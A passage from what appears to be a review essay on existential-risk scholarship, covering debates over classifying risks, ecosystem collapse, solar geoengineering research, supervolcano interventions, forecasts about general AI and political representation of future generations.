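Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of CSER think nobody understands society or the planet well enough to draw this line. They argue that, in practice, people call a danger direct when they can tell a fairly complete story about how it would kill everyone, which is easier to do for technologies that do not exist yet. They point out that Ord calls the argument about AI the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

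Cremer and Kemp want researchers to ask how much a process such as climate change adds to the overall likelihood of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses, rather than whether it "is" an existential risk. Their question is closer to how disasters happen, but answering it requires a harder estimate than Ord's, because the answer depends on the state of everything else. They do not show how to produce that estimate. Until someone does, a rough ranking of hazards is probably still worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full account of the risk.

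### The "third wave"

Beard and Torres place the boring apocalypse in the history of the field, which they divide into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limitations. The second came with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and its interest in the very long-term future. Researchers in the third wave study how risk arises from complex systems and hold a wider range of ethical views.

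Beard and Torres treat Liu and colleagues' paper, along with Avin and colleagues', as one of several new classifications that mark this third wave. The wave had started before their paper. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh combined research on planetary boundaries with research on global catastrophes and asked how much disturbance humanity could absorb. Beard and Torres also stress that the waves did not replace one another and that many researchers have moved between them.

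Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher who campaigns on population issues, made a related complaint. According to Beard and Torres, she says the field prefers "sexy" risks, which arrive suddenly, belong clearly to one group of experts and appeal to people's belief in human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks such as soil erosion, overfishing and water shortages build up gradually, don't fit within a single academic discipline, and come from ordinary behaviour like having children and earning a living.

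Kuhlemann blames population growth for much of this, while Liu and colleagues mention norms that favour large families as one weakness among many. The more important difference is ethical. Kuhlemann thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of what living people would suffer, not because of the future value that would never exist. On that view, the argument for boring apocalypses depends much less on its weakest step, the claim that a collapse would be permanent, because billions of people would suffer either way. Liu and colleagues cannot discount permanence so easily, because they keep Bostrom's definition.

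### How widely researchers use the idea

In 2024, SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted both classifications in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. In their introduction to Liu and colleagues' chapter, they describe its approach to vulnerability and exposure as "now widely adopted" and say that several other chapters use it.

Three years earlier, Cremer and Kemp had written that the new frameworks "found little application thus far". In May 2021 they counted 24 citations of Liu and colleagues' paper and 1,046 of two Bostrom papers combined. The comparison is a little unfair because Bostrom's papers are older, dating from 2002 and 2013. Per paper and per year since publication, they were cited roughly five times as often.

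Cremer and Kemp use the scheme to criticise the field for treating risk and hazard as the same thing. They also want to add a fourth element, response, to cover the dangers people create when they try to reduce a risk. Climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already include this element. Liu and colleagues had raised the same problem as a limitation of their approach, but left it out of the formula.

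CSER's 2025 framework for systemic risk goes further. It includes both the amplification of shocks in a connected world and latent risk, which is dormant now but could become active later, for example after a collapse. These additions help address the gap in the original argument by directing attention to how a local failure could become global and why survivors might not recover, though they do not show that either outcome is likely.

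A fairly small circle of people has carried the idea forward. Kemp is an author of *Democratising Risk* and of the 2025 framework. Beard edited the anthology, wrote the history of the three waves with Torres, and worked on the 2025 framework. The idea can fairly be called "widely adopted" in one part of the field, centred on CSER.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), again including Kemp, surveyed the literature more broadly in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. They searched a large open database and found 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. They then grouped documents that cite the same works and removed groups that had little to do with the subject, which left ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and governance.

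Bostrom's 2002 paper, Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 collection and Ord's *The Precipice* were the most prominent works, both by citations and by the database's relevance score. Jehn and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues among the critics of the older approach, but no cluster is mainly about vulnerability or slow collapse. About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, while ecosystem collapse gets surprisingly little attention.

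These figures probably understate the change. Older works have had more time to collect citations, and many authors seem to cite the early texts for their definitions, as Liu and colleagues do with Bostrom. The search also missed disaster researchers who study fragile societies without using the field's vocabulary.

But there is some evidence against a large influence. One of the ten clusters, on resilience and food security, deals with much the same practical problems as Liu and colleagues, such as how to feed people when agriculture or infrastructure fails. Jehn and colleagues trace this cluster to two papers from 2015, one by Denkenberger and Pearce and one by Baum and others, so this work had begun before anyone in the field wrote about boring apocalypses.

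## How did the other papers reason about risks with little evidence?

Liu and colleagues could point to civilisations that had fallen, but no modern society has gone through a supervolcanic eruption, a collapse of its ecosystems or decades of artificially dimmed sunlight. Contributors who wrote about these dangers had to argue from smaller events, computer models and their own judgement.

### Ecosystem collapse and unknown feedbacks

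Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, ask which kinds of environmental damage could end civilisation rather than just make the world a worse place to live. They go through the planetary boundaries, which Avin and colleagues also used, and look for a way that crossing each one could lead to collapse.

Most of the risks on the list fail this test. Surplus fertiliser creates dead zones in the Gulf of Mexico and spoils groundwater in California, but the damage stays local, and farmers in Africa need more nitrogen. Toxic pollution harms people quickly and visibly, so Kareiva and Carranza expect governments to act in time. They also reject biodiversity loss. Even if half the world's species died out, the number of species in any one place might stay about the same, because species from elsewhere often replace the lost ones. They cannot see how losing that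 many species would end civilisation, and they expect most conservation scientists to be uncomfortable with this conclusion.

That leaves climate change, disruption of the freshwater cycle and ocean acidification. All three affect food or water directly, do their damage after a long delay, and involve positive feedback loops, in which a change causes more of the same change. When ice melts, for example, the darker surface underneath absorbs more sunlight, which melts more ice.

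Most environmental crises that people have overcome had no such loop. The London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, but it did not make the next smog more likely, and it shocked Britain into controlling pollution. The shock from climate change comes late. In a survey that Kareiva and Carranza cite, 70% of Americans believed the planet was warming, but only 40% thought it would harm them.

Kareiva and Carranza also worry about separate stresses that occur together. In India in 2012, a heatwave raised demand for irrigation and air conditioning until the power grid failed, and more than 600 million people lost electricity. In California in 2017, record rain nearly brought down the Oroville Dam, and about 190,000 people had to leave their homes. Some combinations are harder to foresee. In 2016, researchers linked smoke from Central American wildfires to North America's worst recorded outbreak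 of tornadoes.

From this they conclude that the greatest environmental danger is ignorance of feedbacks and interactions. They also survey the highest-grossing films from 1956 to 2016, ten of which are about environmental collapse. Corporations are to blame in four of these films, a short-sighted society in six, and a gap in scientific knowledge in none. The survey is entertaining, but they offer no evidence that the public or politicians get their ideas about risk from these films.

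The main weakness in Kareiva and Carranza's reasoning is a double standard. They dismiss biodiversity loss because the evidence is local and they can't find a way for it to cause global ruin. But their own examples of a blackout, a damaged dam and a tornado outbreak are local too, and they don't fully explain how any of these could end civilisation. An undiscovered feedback could also slow warming rather than speed it up. John Halstead later wrote in *The case for delaying solar geoengineering research* that, according to the median view in the literature, one feared feedback, the release of methane from frozen deposits, poses a negligible risk for at least the next century.

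Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend variety, spare capacity and systems built in separate parts, so that the failure of one does not bring down the rest. They admit that global trade and increasingly similar diets work against this. A government can do these things without knowing what will go wrong, which contradicts their claim that no amount of good government can reduce an unknown threat.

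### Would research on cooling the planet reduce the risk?

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo did this naturally and lowered average temperatures by about half a degree for a few years. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, asks whether scientists should study the technique, on the assumption that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Halstead calls this assumption controversial.

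Halstead puts the existential risk from the environmental effects of climate change at between less than 1% and 3.5%, arguably about 1%. Injecting particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet could remove that risk and might prevent wars that extreme warming would otherwise cause, but it could also start wars. In *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, a summary of the paper, Halstead explains that countries would have to agree on the injection programme for decades, although it would affect their climates differently. Victims of a bad drought or flood would be angry, whether or not the particles had caused it. Research on injection might also weaken governments' will to cut emissions, a problem known as moral hazard, though Halstead finds it extremely unclear whether it would.

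These effects are hard to weigh. If the climate risk is 1%, injection can remove at most one percentage point. Leaving aside wars caused by warming, a programme that added two points of risk from war would do more harm than good, while one that added a tenth of a point would be well worth having. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a war precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Halstead describes the situation as complex cluelessness, a term from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Any trivial act may have vast effects that nobody can foresee, but people can ignore them if there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. In a complex case, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, so people cannot assume that those reasons cancel out.

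Halstead still makes a "tentative case" for research that begins with governance and security. This is reasonable because conflict is the largest unknown in the calculation, and political scientists can study it without releasing any particles. But Halstead's argument ends in cluelessness, so it gives the recommendation only weak support, and Halstead later withdrew it.

In "The case for delaying solar geoengineering research", Halstead argues that the major powers would have to agree before anyone could use the technique, and that Russia in particular would not agree while it still gained from warming. He guesses that agreement would become possible only at around four degrees of warming, which would take at least 50 years even on the highest emissions path. Scientists could therefore wait until about mid-century and still have 20 years to prepare. Starting earlier would risk moral hazard,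 and perhaps the discovery of dangerous ways to manipulate the weather, for no clear benefit.

The change of mind came mostly from a new judgement about timing. That judgement depends on no government acting alone, and Halstead had already called the risk of unilateral action overstated. If a country facing severe heat went ahead with a programme at two degrees of warming, the world would have little research to judge it by.

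### What if the cooling stopped?

If an injection programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly. This termination shock is one of the eight scenarios in Avin and colleagues' table. Halstead thinks people overstate the risk, and Parker and Irvine (2018) largely support that view. They find no reason to dismiss the threat, but they argue that a robust injection system should be easy to build if current projections about the technique are right. Governments would also have a strong motive to keep it running.

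Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, are more worried about a second disaster that stops the particle injection. A nuclear war, for instance, might kill the people and destroy the equipment that maintain the particle layer, and rapid warming would then hit the survivors. The danger would grow with the amount of warming the particles had been offsetting. Tang and Kemp cannot say whether injection would be worse than the warming it prevents, but they consider heavy reliance on it imprudent.

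The two papers are compatible. Spare aircraft and factories in several countries would protect a programme against accidents and local politics, but less well against a global catastrophe. Halstead's confidence seems justified for a small programme in a stable world. It is harder to defend for a large one, especially since Halstead's main worry is conflict between states.

### The cancelled SPICE experiment

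While Halstead asks whether the research should happen, Currie asks in *Geoengineering Tensions* how attempts to govern a field affect it. Currie's example is a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its scientists planned to fly a tethered balloon with a one-kilometre hose and spray a small amount of water, to test equipment that might one day carry particles.

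In September 2011 the research council that funded SPICE postponed the flight because the team had not discussed it enough with the public. More than 50 campaign groups signed an open letter against the project. The scientists cancelled the flight in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a possible conflict of interest, because one investigator had applied to patent the technology.

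The water was harmless, and Currie thinks the opponents were mainly concerned with what the flight stood for. Research makes it possible to use geoengineering, and once governments can use it, they may cut emissions less. A safety limit on experiments doesn't prevent this. Scientists often declare that geoengineering is no substitute for cutting emissions, but Currie points out that the worry is about how governments will behave, not how they should.

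Currie's more original point is that career incentives steer scientists away from geoengineering. Scientists get credit for publishing often in the main journals of their own discipline, but geoengineering research needs several disciplines and expensive field tests, and many of its ideas will probably fail. Long public consultations make the work even less attractive, and cancelling a flagship project encourages young researchers and funders to put their efforts elsewhere.

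Currie would keep the oversight, but wants those who add it to also give scientists new rewards for doing the research. Currie also wants governments to tie research to money for cutting emissions and to progress on international agreements. It is a pity that Currie leaves the design of these measures to others, because tying research to emissions cuts and agreements would need the international cooperation whose absence makes geoengineering dangerous.

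The evidence is also thin. Currie notes that six years passed without a field test of aerosol spraying and suggests that SPICE "could take some of the blame", but gives no figures for grants, publications or researchers who left the field. A Harvard group announced a similar balloon project in March 2017, so the cancellation had not deterred everyone. Harvard ended that project in 2024 without making the planned flight, which fits Currie's account but does not prove it.

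Currie and Halstead ask different questions, but both take moral hazard seriously and see the main problems as political. Halstead's original proposal would avoid some of the difficulties Currie describes, because studying treaties and security doesn't require a balloon experiment.

Halstead and Currie differ on whether research can be delayed. Halstead's later argument assumes that governments can start research when they need it. If Currie is right about careers, a field that stays empty until 2050 will then have few experienced people and little standing with funders, and 20 years may not be enough. But Currie mostly assumes that the research is worth having, which Halstead found hard to establish. A sensible compromise would be to keep a small group working on governance and computer models, though even this carries some moral hazard.

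### Holding down a supervolcano

David Denkenberger and Robert Blair took a more practical approach in *Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (2018). They had found only five earlier proposals for preventing or weakening an eruption, so they drew up a list of 64. The ideas include venting the magma, strengthening the rock above it, containing the erupted material and triggering a smaller eruption. They assessed the feasibility and risk of the 38 more promising ones qualitatively.

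Denkenberger and Blair favour two methods that put more weight on the magma chamber, so that the magma needs more pressure to break through. Engineers could build dams to hold water above the chamber, or cover the ground with soil. They calculate that a year of work on dams, or 15 years of work with soil, would delay an eruption by about a century. At Yellowstone, a layer of loose material only 25 centimetres deep might be enough.

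They describe these figures as accurate to within a factor of ten, so an estimated century could be a decade or a thousand years. The paper leaves costs to future work. In an online summary (2018), Denkenberger roughly estimates that using water or soil would probably pay for itself, even counting only the benefits to people alive today. But Denkenberger would still first prepare food that can be produced without sunlight, because this would prevent most of the harm and make stopping the eruption less valuable.

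Readers of the summary raised two good objections. One was that the paper assumes such eruptions happen about once every 10,000 years, while other estimates range from once every 30,000 to once every 130,000 years. The chance of an eruption in any century falls from about 1% at the paper's rate to less than 0.1% at the lowest rate, which makes a century's delay worth less than a tenth as much.

The other objection is that an average delay of a century might not give people much time to find a permanent solution. If pressure in the chamber rises steadily, the extra weight makes an eruption in the next 50 years much less likely. But if the pressure rises in large jumps, about once every thousand years, the next jump could overwhelm the extra weight. An eruption soon would then still be about 90% as likely as before, even though the average delay is also a century. Denkenberger called this a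 good question in 2021 but had done no further work on adding weight, because food seemed cheaper and would help in several kinds of disaster.

A cost estimate might not have settled much. A NASA study put the price of cooling Yellowstone's magma chamber at $3.46 billion, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (2024). The same study allows up to 50,000 years for the cooling to finish, so a price given to three significant figures seems too precise.

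Small interventions offer better evidence. Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023), in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, describe Lake Nyos in Cameroon, where volcanic gas killed 1,700 people in 1986. Engineers first tested drawing off the gas with a garden hose, then used larger pipes, and by 2018 had made the lake safe. At Kelud in Indonesia, tunnels drained most of a crater lake and made the mudflows from the 1951 eruption much smaller. But the eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, the lake refilled, and mudflows killed 300 people in 1966.

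Nobody can test a supervolcano intervention on a small scale, and a failed attempt could be disastrous. Cassidy and colleagues conclude that the risks are too great to justify intervention in the near future, but that the possible benefits justify research. Guiding research also seems the right use for Denkenberger and Blair's numbers. They can help volcanologists choose which ideas to study, but they are far too uncertain to justify building anything.

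### Was talk of general AI premature?

Aicardi and her colleagues worked on the ethics of the Human Brain Project and used foresight exercises to look for problems that its research might cause. In a complaint that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote, they called talk of general AI premature, which is a forecast, and made a separate claim about where people's attention should go.

The forecast has held up poorly. As of late 2026, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Eight years was not a long time to prepare for such systems, and people who began thinking about them before 2018 did not start too early.

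The point about attention does not depend on the forecast, because a narrow system can do harm however far general AI has advanced. The European Union's ban on apps that make fake nude images, for example, took effect only in December 2026. But Aicardi and colleagues needed evidence that speculation about general AI had taken time or money from the problems of specialised systems, and the quoted passage contains none. The division between general and specialised AI has also become less useful, because companies now use general models for many specialised jobs. A regulator who studies how a general model treats job applicants is working on both subjects.

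### A voice for future generations

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan ask how British politics could take account of people not yet born, who cannot vote. They compare institutions in Singapore, Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland and Wales to find out why some lasted and others failed. Finland has a parliamentary committee for the future, and Wales has a commissioner for future generations, created by a 2015 law. Israel's parliament also had a commissioner, from 2001, but let the post lapse after one term.

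Jones and colleagues found that British politicians hardly discussed the interests of future generations. The researchers considered awareness a necessary first step, so they recommended an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations and launched it in January 2018, eight months before the special issue came out.

All-party groups are informal, so this one was easy to set up. It needed interested members of both houses but no new law. Such groups can hold meetings and publish reports, but they cannot block a bill or make a minister answer questions. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the group would lead to something more permanent.

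Comparing six places can show why an institution for future people survives, but not which model protects them best, because the places have different political systems and the people meant to benefit will not be around to judge for decades. Israel's experience suggests that a parliament can easily drop a body that represents people without votes, and an informal group is at least as easy to drop.
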